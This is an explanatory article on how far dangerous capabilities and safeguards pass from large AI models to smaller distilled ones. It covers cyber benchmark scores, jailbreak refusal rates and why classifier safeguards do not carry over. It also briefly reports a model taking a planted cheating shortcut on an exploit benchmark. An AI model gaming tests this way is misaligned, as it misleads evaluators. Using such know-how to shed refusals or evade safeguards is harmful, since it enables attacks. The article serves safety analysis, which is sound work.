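# Restricting dangerous capabilities in smaller AI models distilled from stronger ones

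## What is distillation, and which restrictions can it carry over?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the teacher is usually a developer's biggest and most expensive model, and the student is a smaller one meant for far more users. The aim is for the student to retain as much of the teacher's ability as possible at a fraction of the running cost.

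The strongest models have dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer systems or helping with laboratory work on viruses and toxins, so developers restrict what users can get out of them. A restriction can be a gap in what the model knows, a trained habit of declining certain requests, a filter that runs alongside the model, or a rule about who may use it. Whether a restriction on the teacher also limits the student depends on the type of restriction and on what the student saw in training.

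When developers release a model, they report its tests and safeguards in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Roughly, this means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Critical is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires specified safeguards. OpenAI got some of its biology results on Astra from a helpful-only model, an internal version without refusal training, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have answered. The company also tests its models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

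Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, joined the family on September 22, 2026, and OpenAI rates both one threshold lower in cybersecurity, at High. They are smaller siblings of Astra, meaning smaller or cheaper models from the same developer and family. The term doesn't indicate whether OpenAI distilled them from Astra.

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training teaches the model to give more probability to the token that comes next in a real text. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) calls this a one-hot target, because all the probability is on one token. The original form of distillation replaces the one-hot target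 with the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

The extra information is in the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave the method its name, explains this with image recognition. A good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The ratio between the two reflects which kinds of object the model treats as similar, information that the label "BMW" does not contain.

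Because these small probabilities hardly affect the loss, Hinton and his co-authors soften them with a temperature T. If the teacher's logits are v₁, v₂ and so on, its softened probabilities are

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

and the student's probabilities qᵢ come from its own logits zᵢ in the same way. The loss to minimise is then

L = T² · KL(p ‖ q) = T² · Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's and equals zero when the two agree. The 2015 paper writes the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL form only by an amount that the student cannot change, so the two give the same training.

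Suppose that the teacher scores three candidate tokens at 4, 2 and 0.

| Token | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| B | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

Doubling the temperature takes A down from 0.867 and raises C more than fivefold, while the order of the three stays the same.

A student with logits 4, 0 and 2 gives A the same probability as the teacher but swaps the probabilities of B and C. If the real text continues with A, ordinary training gives this student the same loss as a perfect copy of the teacher, −ln 0.867, or 0.14, because both give A a probability of 0.867. The distillation loss is zero for the perfect copy, but for the student with the swap it is 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2, so the higher temperature makes the mistake about unlikely tokens count for more.

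Multiplying the distillation loss by T² keeps its gradients roughly the same size when the temperature changes. The gradient for each student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, and at high temperatures qᵢ − pᵢ itself shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so without the factor the gradient would shrink as 1/T². This matters because developers often add a second loss on the true next token, and changing the temperature would otherwise alter the balance between the two losses. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels. Settings vary in practice, and *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors in distilled language models, uses a temperature of 2 and a mixing weight of 0.5.

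In the 2015 paper's first test, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) finds a related gain in language models. Students trained on a GPT-2 teacher's probabilities reach a given loss in fewer steps than students trained on the raw text, most clearly on text where the next token is hard to predict.

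### Training on text the teacher writes

The teacher's probabilities take up a lot of storage, and only someone with close access to the teacher can get them all. A simpler method uses only the teacher's written answers. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, often discards the bad answers, and trains the student to reproduce the rest token by token. The target is one-hot again, except that the teacher chose the token. The student therefore learns from a sample of the teacher's behaviour on those prompts.

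Since 2025, the teacher's answers have often come with reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. A trace shows the student how the teacher broke a problem down, where it checked its work and when it changed its approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek used traces from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these students learned from about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had curated with R1, and DeepSeek found that they outperformed small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

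Training text written by the teacher contains the teacher's mistakes but never the student's. This is a weakness because the deployed student has to continue from its own earlier words, including bad ones. Another method therefore has the student write the answers during training. At each position, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token given the student's text so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student starts to go wrong, the teacher's probabilities show how a stronger model would continue from there.

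Developers combine these methods. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from Google DeepMind, describes training the student first on the teacher's probabilities, then on answers written mostly by a larger teacher. It also describes distillation on the student's own output.

### Why developers distil, and what they disclose

Developers distil models mainly to cut costs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists these benefits in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation*: cheaper operation, faster responses, models small enough to run on a user's own device, and tuning for particular tasks. The brief distinguishes authorised distillation, done inside a company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, in which outsiders train on a company's outputs without permission.

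Distillation also improves quality at a given size. The Gemma team trained a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, adjusted during training) on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when trained with the teacher. Theory recommends only a tenth as many tokens for a model of that size, so adding more text would have been a poor substitute for the teacher.

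Several makers document their use of distillation. In the Gemma 2 family, the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters learned from a teacher's probabilities, but the 27-billion-parameter model did not. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google also used distillation for the smaller models in that commercial series, "Flash size and below", as it had in the Gemini 1.5 series. Storing a probability for every entry in the vocabulary would take a lot of space, so Google stores an approximation with only k entries for each token of training text. This still multiplies storage and data traffic by k, but Google judges the improvement in its small models worth the increase.

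*The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes how Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that was still in training when Maverick was released. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them on any one token, while Behemoth has nearly two trillion. Meta calls the process codistillation and used it during pre-training, the first long phase in which a model learns from general text. As training went on, the loss function changed the relative weight it gave to the teacher's probabilities and the true tokens.

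DeepSeek, by contrast, used other companies' models as students. It fine-tuned, on R1's output, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it says it published the distilled models to widen access to powerful AI with lower energy use.

Developers have published less about the training of many other models. OpenAI says the two cheaper GPT-6 models "use the same types of data and training as GPT-6 Astra", which could mean either that Astra wrote much of their training data or that all three were trained separately on similar material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data but does not identify those models in its description of the training process. Readers therefore have to use such a model's measured behaviour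 to infer what it could have inherited.

### Four places where a restriction can sit

A teacher may lack dangerous knowledge because its developer used data filtering, which removes dangerous material before training, or unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge a model already has. If either method worked completely, the teacher's outputs contain nothing dangerous for the student to learn. But the student may still acquire the knowledge from its own pre-training data or, if it starts from another company's model, as DeepSeek's did, from the data used to train that model. The restriction therefore carries over only if all the student's other sources lack the knowledge too.

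The reverse case is more troublesome. The teacher has the knowledge, and the developer tries to keep it out of the student by leaving the topic out of the distillation data. In a digit-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data used to train the student. On the test set, the student misread 133 of 1,010 threes. Most of these errors came from a single number, the student's bias term for "3", which was too low. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the errors fell to 14, which meant the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. The teacher's outputs for images of other digits had carried the information, since some 2s look a little like a 3 and the teacher's probabilities reflected that.

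How far this extends to dangerous skills is uncertain. There are only ten digits, and every training example included the teacher's probability that the answer was "3". Writing a working exploit takes a long chain of correct steps, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a student could learn such a chain from a teacher's probabilities on cooking recipes. It could plausibly learn part of the chain from probabilities on ordinary programming, where many of the same steps occur. The experiment does show that leaving a topic out of the distillation data doesn't guarantee that the student will know nothing about it.

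Trained refusal is also stored in the weights, but as behaviour. A student can learn it like any other behaviour if the teacher already has it during distillation and the training data elicit it. A helpful-only teacher has no trained refusals to pass on, and a teacher may not have them yet during pre-training, because developers usually add them later. Meta describes Llama 4's codistillation as part of pre-training and separately mentions safety data in post-training, the later phase that turns a raw model into an assistant. This suggests that Maverick's refusals come more from its own post-training than from its teacher, Behemoth.

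A student model can inherit its teacher's safety training indirectly, as in DeepSeek's pipeline. To make R1 safer, DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, and used its scores during R1's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained the students on R1's outputs without reinforcement learning, so the safety scores could affect the students only through their effect on the outputs DeepSeek selected.

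Training a student on the teacher's probabilities might transfer more of the teacher's tendency to refuse than training on its text does. On a borderline chemistry question that the teacher usually answers, the teacher may still assign a few per cent probability to the opening words of a refusal. A student trained to match the full distribution learns that probability, whereas a single sampled answer usually contains no sign of it. If the developer stores only the top k probabilities, the training data omits any refusal opening that falls outside them. This is an inference from the loss function, not a measured result.

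A system-level safeguard, by contrast, is a classifier, monitor or account rule that runs outside the model's weights, so distillation does not copy it. Anthropic's two releases of June 2026 show this separation. Fable 5 is open to the general public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, yet Anthropic states that Fable has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". Neither was distilled from the other. Fable has extra safeguards, some of which are lifted for Mythos.

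The safeguards are mainly classifiers, which Anthropic's launch post describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. In Anthropic's own apps, when a classifier flags a request about cyberattacks, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Most requests about biology and chemistry are handled the same way. Anthropic reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no such fallback. In cyber evaluations with Fable set to block flagged requests outright, the classifiers kept it from making any progress, though these evaluations did not include attempts to bypass them. Fable used the same weights as the strongest cyber model Anthropic had tested.

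Suppose Anthropic distilled a small model from these weights by using their output probabilities directly. The teacher would be Mythos 5, whatever the product was called, and the student would have no classifier. Someone who instead collected Fable's answers through the app would get different data, because Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests. The safeguard would weaken the training data in those areas, but the student would still have no safeguard of its own. Fable's modest cyber results are therefore a poor guide to what a student of the same weights could learn, and Mythos's are more relevant. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the next model.

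Some safeguards cannot be transferred to a student model. For example, OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra that read its activations, the numbers passing through the network as it writes. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. When it released Astra's siblings, Sol and Luna, OpenAI also chose safeguards separately for each, based on its rating of their capabilities. It gave them the set it had used for the corresponding GPT-5.6 models.

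Access rules, which set who may use a model and in what form, are the restrictions most external to the model. OpenAI offers qualified security researchers fewer cyber refusals through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic planned a similar scheme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers removed and the cyber ones kept, which would make a third configuration of the same weights. Such rules don't apply to a student model unless the developer writes new ones for it. In April 2025, nobody outside Meta could download Llama 4 Behemoth, but anyone who accepted the licence could download Maverick, which was distilled from it. Meta said it was holding Behemoth back because training had not finished, not for safety, but an access restriction imposed for safety would also fail to carry over.

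### What the training data leave open

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a developer collects 100,000 answers from a teacher and trains a student on them. The set could contain no refusals, 100 refusals (0.1%) or 2,000 refusals (2%).

For simplicity, this calculation covers only the opening words of each refusal. A student that has not learned to refuse might give those words a probability of 0.01, and one that has might give them 0.90. The loss per refusal would then be −ln 0.01 = 4.61 for the first and −ln 0.90 = 0.11 for the second, so learning to refuse lowers the loss by 4.50 on each refusal. Averaged over all 100,000 answers, the reduction is 0.09 with 2,000 refusals, 0.0045 with 100, and zero with none.

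The training loss is an average over the requests in the data, so requests outside the data don't affect it. If the data contain no request for malware, two students that behave identically on all 100,000 training prompts have exactly the same loss, even if one declines every request for malware and the other writes it. Training may still make one behaviour more likely, through the student's starting weights and the way it generalises from the data, but a developer cannot tell which from the loss.

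Although the figure for 100 refusals is small, a student can learn to decline requests from few examples if those requests are easy to recognise and nothing else in the data encourages it to answer them. It may also learn too narrowly. If all 100 refusals concern malware, the student sees no example of declining to help grow a virus. Some refusals also have nothing to do with danger. The Gemma team kept some in its data to make the model less likely to invent facts, and 2,000 such refusals would add little protection against misuse.

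A data set may contain no refusals for several reasons. The prompts may all be harmless. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, finds that the data sets typically consist of maths or coding problems with checked reasoning traces from R1, and such problems would rarely lead to a refusal. Alternatively, the prompts may have included dangerous ones, and the developer discarded the refusals as failed answers. In the worst case, a helpful-only teacher answered the dangerous prompts in full, and training then rewards the student for complying with dangerous requests. All these sets would show the same count of refusals, so the count is of little use without the prompts.

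The student has often had refusal training before distillation begins. If the distillation data is harmless, the loss doesn't directly reward or penalise changes to those refusals. But the refusals depend on weights that also serve other purposes, and training on 100,000 maths solutions changes many of those weights. Afterwards, the student may still refuse dangerous requests, or it may have become more willing to answer requests of any kind. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief that adversarial distillation can produce models that keep strong coding ability but learn little, if any, of the source model's safety training. A developer working with its own models doesn't have to rely on the student inheriting refusals. It can add refusals on the relevant topics to the data, repeat the refusal training afterwards, and test the finished student with its outside safeguards switched off.

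## How much dangerous skill reaches the smaller model?

A smaller model's abilities limit how dangerous it can be, whether or not it refuses harmful requests. Researchers can study how much ability passes from a teacher by training students under controlled conditions or by comparing a finished model with a stronger one from the same family. OpenAI has published both kinds of results for cyberattack skills. The controlled study is better evidence about causes, though it is less informative than the comparisons about the models people actually use.

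### What exact reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) describes an internal study of how cyber skill passes from teacher to student. OpenAI hides its models' exact reasoning traces and instead shows users a summary, along with the final answers and the model's interactions with tools. The study measured how much more cyber skill a student gains when it has the exact traces than when it trains on what users can see.

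Every training run started from the same pretrained student, so differences in starting knowledge can't explain the result. The training material was a teacher's work on programming and defensive security, according to the Spanish news report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKDIARIO). The students first learned to reproduce the teacher's text through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI then gave them some reinforcement learning and compared them on cybersecurity benchmarks.

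After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on visible material. After reinforcement learning, OKDIARIO reports, it stayed ahead only at the largest compute budget OpenAI tried, and the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the budget is for inference, the computation a finished model spends on a task. That report and O'Shei's (2026) blog post, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, both omit the reversal at smaller budgets, which makes the advantage look more general than it was. The blog post says without qualification that the trace-trained students did better after both stages.

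The length of the traces may explain the reversal. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), two large teachers each wrote about 283,000 correct reasoning traces, and two other models compressed them to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. Training on the compressed traces made the students' own outputs 3 to 19 times shorter, so a student trained on full traces evidently learns to write at length. If that happened in OpenAI's study too, a small budget could have run out before the trace-trained student finished, while a large one gave the longer reasoning enough room to help. This is an inference from experiments outside cybersecurity. Reinforcement learning may also have helped the other student develop its own reasoning, in which case the traces would add less.

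OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skill. The results support this conclusion when the student uses a lot of computation per task. When it uses little, hiding the reasoning traces may make no difference, or may even steer whoever is training the student towards data that works better. The study also used only one pretrained student, and a much larger or smaller one might respond differently.

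Another limit is that the gap between the two students measures only what exact traces add to the visible material, so it doesn't show how much the student learned from the visible material itself. Unlike an outsider, a developer distilling its own model has the exact traces and can use them.

### How harmless coding work can teach attack skills

The study's training material was defensive or ordinary work, but OpenAI measured skills that matter for attack. OpenAI warns that a model trained on many harmless coding outputs may learn things that also apply to offensive tasks. Debugging is a clear example of this overlap.

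Suppose a programmer asks a model why a program crashes when it opens certain files. The model reads unfamiliar code, follows the data from the file to the point of the crash, guesses which line is at fault, runs a small test to check the guess, and then writes a fix. Someone looking for a flaw to exploit needs to do all of this except write the fix. Distillation trains the smaller model on every token of the session, whether a step helps only defenders or also helps attackers.

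Difficult attacks also depend heavily on general problem-solving. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from several systems, and built or repaired their own tools. A student model could learn much of that from ordinary engineering work.

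Training on ordinary work probably teaches a student model some attack skills better than others. Programmers spend a lot of time finding bugs and very little using them to take control of other people's computers. A student that had seen only everyday programming would have to learn how to exploit bugs from its pretraining data or work it out for itself. However, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a model can gain dangerous skill from outputs that a safeguarded model is permitted to give.

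### The cyber scores of GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna

OpenAI's system card for Astra gives results on five cyber tests for Astra and two smaller models in the same family. These results are part of the evidence behind the Critical and High ratings. The last column of the table below shows Sol's score divided by Astra's.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Luna | Sol's share of Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
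| ExploitBench | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% | 82% |
| ExploitBench, internal port | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% | 17% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% | 78% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 22.1% | 11.6% | 52% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an attack. The model receives a description of the flaw, the source code and the patch, but no example exploit. It has to build up exploit primitives, which are limited abilities that the software should never grant, such as reading off-limits memory. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the benchmark contains 41 flaws discovered after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

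Models get credit for progress through the levels, so Sol's 81.7% is not the share of attacks it completed. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the benchmark, the leading US models averaged 76.2% but reached the top level on only 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% but never reached the top level. Luna's 43.4% may therefore include few complete exploits.

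The internal port is OpenAI's own version, which uses flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026 according to its label. It tests whether a model can produce a working exploit. Sol's best success rate at any setting was 5.5%.

SEC-Bench Pro tests an earlier stage of an attack, in which the model has to find flaws in large JavaScript engines, including V8 and Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey. ExploitGym again tests whether the model can build working exploits. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese company Z.AI use it, according to Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*.

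Sandbox Bench tests models against 22 pieces of software: five runtimes, which execute programs; fourteen parsers, which read incoming data; and three egress proxies, which control traffic leaving a closed environment. Astra succeeded against four runtimes, five parsers and one proxy. Sol and Luna each succeeded against only one target, a runtime. With so few targets, one success is consistent with an underlying success rate of about 1% to 22%, and ten successes with a rate of about 27% to 65% (95% Wilson intervals). Astra's lead is too large to attribute to luck, but the results don't establish whether Sol or Luna is more capable.

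### Why the drop is uneven

Sol's score ranges from 82% of Astra's on ExploitBench to 10% on Sandbox Bench. Contamination is part of the reason. OpenAI warns that the ExploitBench results may be too high because the models could have seen these older flaws in training. A model that has read how someone exploited a flaw can recall the solution, but it has to work out how to exploit a newly disclosed one. On the port of ExploitBench to newly disclosed flaws, Astra's score falls from 100% to 31.5% and Sol's from 81.7% to 5.5%.

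Contamination can't explain the whole drop, because the port also appears to count only working exploits, while ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Astra has also reached the top of the ExploitBench scale, so a harder version might have shown a wider gap between Astra and Sol. The port is the better guide for judging attacks on newly disclosed flaws. But attackers also exploit old flaws in software that nobody has updated, so a high score on historical flaws is still a reason for concern, even if memory accounts for some of it.

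Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose an attack takes n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the attack with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.97 for a stronger model and 0.90 for a weaker one, they complete a 5-step attack 86% and 59% of the time, so the weaker model succeeds about two-thirds as often. For a 30-step attack, the rates are 40% and 4%, so the weaker model succeeds about a tenth as often.

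These probabilities are hypothetical, and a real model can go back and repair a failed step. But the effect would help explain why Sol comes fairly close to Astra at finding flaws but falls far behind at exploiting recent ones. If the weaker model's reliability rose from 0.90 to 0.95 per step, its success rate over 30 steps would rise from 4% to 21%. A smaller model that scores near zero on long attacks may therefore need only a modest improvement to reach a worrying score.

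Averages also hide a good deal of variation between flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports on tests in which AISLE, a company that does AI-assisted bug hunting, gave smaller models code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Claude Mythos Preview. All eight models recognised a memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including GPT-OSS-20b, which has only 3.6 billion active parameters. On a flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the full published exploit chain, but Qwen3 32B judged the code to be safe. AISLE gave the models the relevant snippets, which made the task much easier than finding the flaw in a whole operating system. These results are evidence that small models can recognise serious bugs, and weaker evidence that they could carry out an attack from start to finish.

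Scores also depend on how many tokens a model produces. On SEC-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Sol does about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when both produce a similar number of tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 79.1% by using more. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol does better at comparable token counts, but GPT-5.6 Sol again has the higher maximum, 30.3% against 22.1%, with substantially more tokens. Reporting one score per model would leave out this effect, just as testing at a single budget would have missed the reversal in OpenAI's distillation study. OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Sol shows no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber capability.

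Cheating may also distort comparisons between model generations. Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's developers, told Bloomberg that his team expected models to look for shortcuts and built a mechanism to detect them (Doan and Anderson). OpenAI planted a shortcut in some difficult ExploitGym problems as a test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and solved the real problem in 0.3%, while none of the three GPT-6 models tried it. Differences within the GPT-6 family are therefore less likely to come from this kind of cheating.

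The gap between Astra and Sol is much smaller on some biology tests than on cyber tests. OpenAI gave both models four hard prediction tasks in biology, and Sol did marginally better on two of them. It scored 0.534 to Astra's 0.528 at predicting how well variants of a virus shell package genetic material, and 0.463 to 0.45 on a task about coronavirus entry into cells. Astra did better on the other two, which involved protein function and the joint evolution of viruses and bacterial DNA. A developer that had tested only cyber skills would have expected Sol to trail by more. Predicting biological data may require fewer long chains of dependent steps than writing exploits does.

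The gap between sibling models also changes with each release. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. In AISI's test on the simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond to the attack. According to Help Net Security, a router misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

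GPT-6 Sol might well fail this test too, because it performs similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Sol's performance is harder to predict. The reported AISI results do not include it, and Astra improved over the same period, so GPT-6 Sol's scores are a poor basis for estimating those of GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Separating distillation from other causes

The GPT-6 scores don't show how much of Sol's or Luna's skill came from Astra. OpenAI's description of their training doesn't make clear whether it distilled either model from Astra, and Sol could score 81.7% on ExploitBench either way. If Astra and one of these models both recognise an old flaw, they may have learned about it from the same public description.

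A large gap is equally hard to interpret. Luna's zero on the internal port could mean that distillation transmits little of the relevant skill. It could also mean that Luna is too small to use what it learned, that OpenAI trained it on less security work, or that there was no distillation.

When models come from different companies, a gap in skill has even more possible causes. The headline of The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain why the model lags so far behind on exploits. Copying only the easier parts of a teacher's behaviour might produce such a gap, but so might having less computing power or less training on security tasks.

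To isolate the teacher's effect, an experimenter has to change only the model that writes the answers, keeping the student's starting weights, the prompts, the amount of training and all later training fixed. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, used this approach to study odd behaviours in Google's Gemini models, such as confusion about the date. They found small sets of prompts where switching to a different teacher removed the behaviour but dropping the prompts from the training data did not. Dropping prompts alone could have missed the teacher's influence. The same swap would work for cyber skill, with a strong and a weak teacher answering identical programming questions.

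A student may also improve just from more practice at a kind of task. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of a more advanced one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its performance improved. But a self-distilled version, trained on its own outputs, reached the same score, so the stronger teacher had added nothing measurable on that test. Without that control, the researchers would probably have credited the teacher with the improvement. The result comes from a company that sells specialised models. Exploit writing may also depend more than financial reasoning does on knowledge that a weaker model lacks, in which case a strong teacher would matter more.

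A cybersecurity version of the experiment could train several copies of one student model and test them on the same recent software flaws. The scores here are hypothetical.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 10% |
| The student's own successful answers | 16% |
| A stronger teacher's visible outputs | 22% |
| The stronger teacher's outputs with exact traces | 25% |

The last student gains 15 points, of which 6 come from practice, 6 from the stronger teacher's visible outputs, and 3 from the exact traces. Only the 3-point difference corresponds to the main comparison in OpenAI's study. Someone who compared the last student with the untrained one would attribute all 15 points to the teacher, which contributed 9.

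For the comparison to be valid, the flaws in the test would have to be newer than the training data of both teacher and student, since a teacher that remembered a solution could pass it on. The experimenter would need to repeat each run, because two students trained on the same data can differ by chance, and to test at several inference budgets, because the ranking of OpenAI's students depended on the budget. A useful addition would be a student trained on the strong teacher's ordinary programming work, with all security tasks removed, and a control trained on its own answers to the same tasks. Any lead the student had over the control would show how much attack skill the teacher passes on through harmless code alone.

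## Do refusals and other trained limits survive in the smaller model?

A less skilled model can be easier to misuse than a stronger one if it refuses less reliably. In the GPT-6 family, Sol and Luna respond safely to plainly dangerous biology requests about as often as Astra does, but they fail far more often when an attacker words the request to get past their refusal training. In experiments on open models, distillation itself often weakened the student's existing refusals, even when the training data was harmless.

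### Plain and adversarial requests in the GPT-6 family

OpenAI ran two kinds of refusal test on the GPT-6 models without its production safeguards, so the results reflect the models' own training. One test uses severe, dual-use and benign biology requests. Dual-use requests are about work with both legitimate and harmful applications.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
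|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe response | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use: safe response | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Benign: no needless refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

On severe requests, GPT-6 Sol matches Astra, and Luna is 1.3 points behind. All three do better than GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, but they also refuse slightly more benign requests. GPT-6 Sol refuses 3.6% of the benign requests and Luna 4.2%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

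For the other test, OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks against its GPT models. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it harder for a model to pass just because it has seen similar attacks before. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Adversarial prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
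|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

On the severe biology prompts, Astra fails 1.8% of the time, Sol 18.7% and Luna 27.0%. Sol fails about ten times as often as Astra, and Luna about fifteen times, but these ratios are rough because Astra failed so rarely. Judging by the width of OpenAI's confidence intervals, each category had about 400 prompts. Astra would then have failed about seven, and the true ratio for Sol could be anywhere from about 5 to 22. Astra still clearly fails less often than the other two, since its confidence interval is far from theirs.

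The gap matters most when an attacker keeps trying. If every prompt succeeded independently at these rates, ten prompts would get at least one unsafe answer from Astra 17% of the time, from Sol 87% and from Luna 96%. Repetition probably helps an attacker less than this, because a model that resists one prompt will often resist similar ones. OpenAI also ran a test in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. All three GPT-6 models did better on this test than earlier models.

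The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably smaller than it looks in the table. OpenAI points out that the prompts were meant to jailbreak earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. An attacker who developed prompts against GPT-6 Sol or Luna might succeed more often than these attackers did.

Cybersecurity is an exception to the pattern, with Luna refusing 87.5% of the adversarial prompts and Sol 79.8%, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including when a request is legitimate. Luna's over-refusal rate on benign biology requests is only 0.6 points above Sol's, which is weak support for this explanation. A general tendency to refuse should also have helped Luna on the adversarial biology prompts, where it did worst. Over-refusal could still explain the result if Luna is especially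 cautious about cybersecurity.

The three GPT-6 models are again close together on less hostile cyber requests. In OpenAI's production-chat test, Astra responds safely in 97.0% of these conversations, Sol in 95.7% and Luna in 95.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly better, at 98.3%. So this generation is much more resistant to biology jailbreaks but slightly less safe in more typical cyber conversations. In simulated environments where the model acts through tools, all three GPT-6 models score above 98%.

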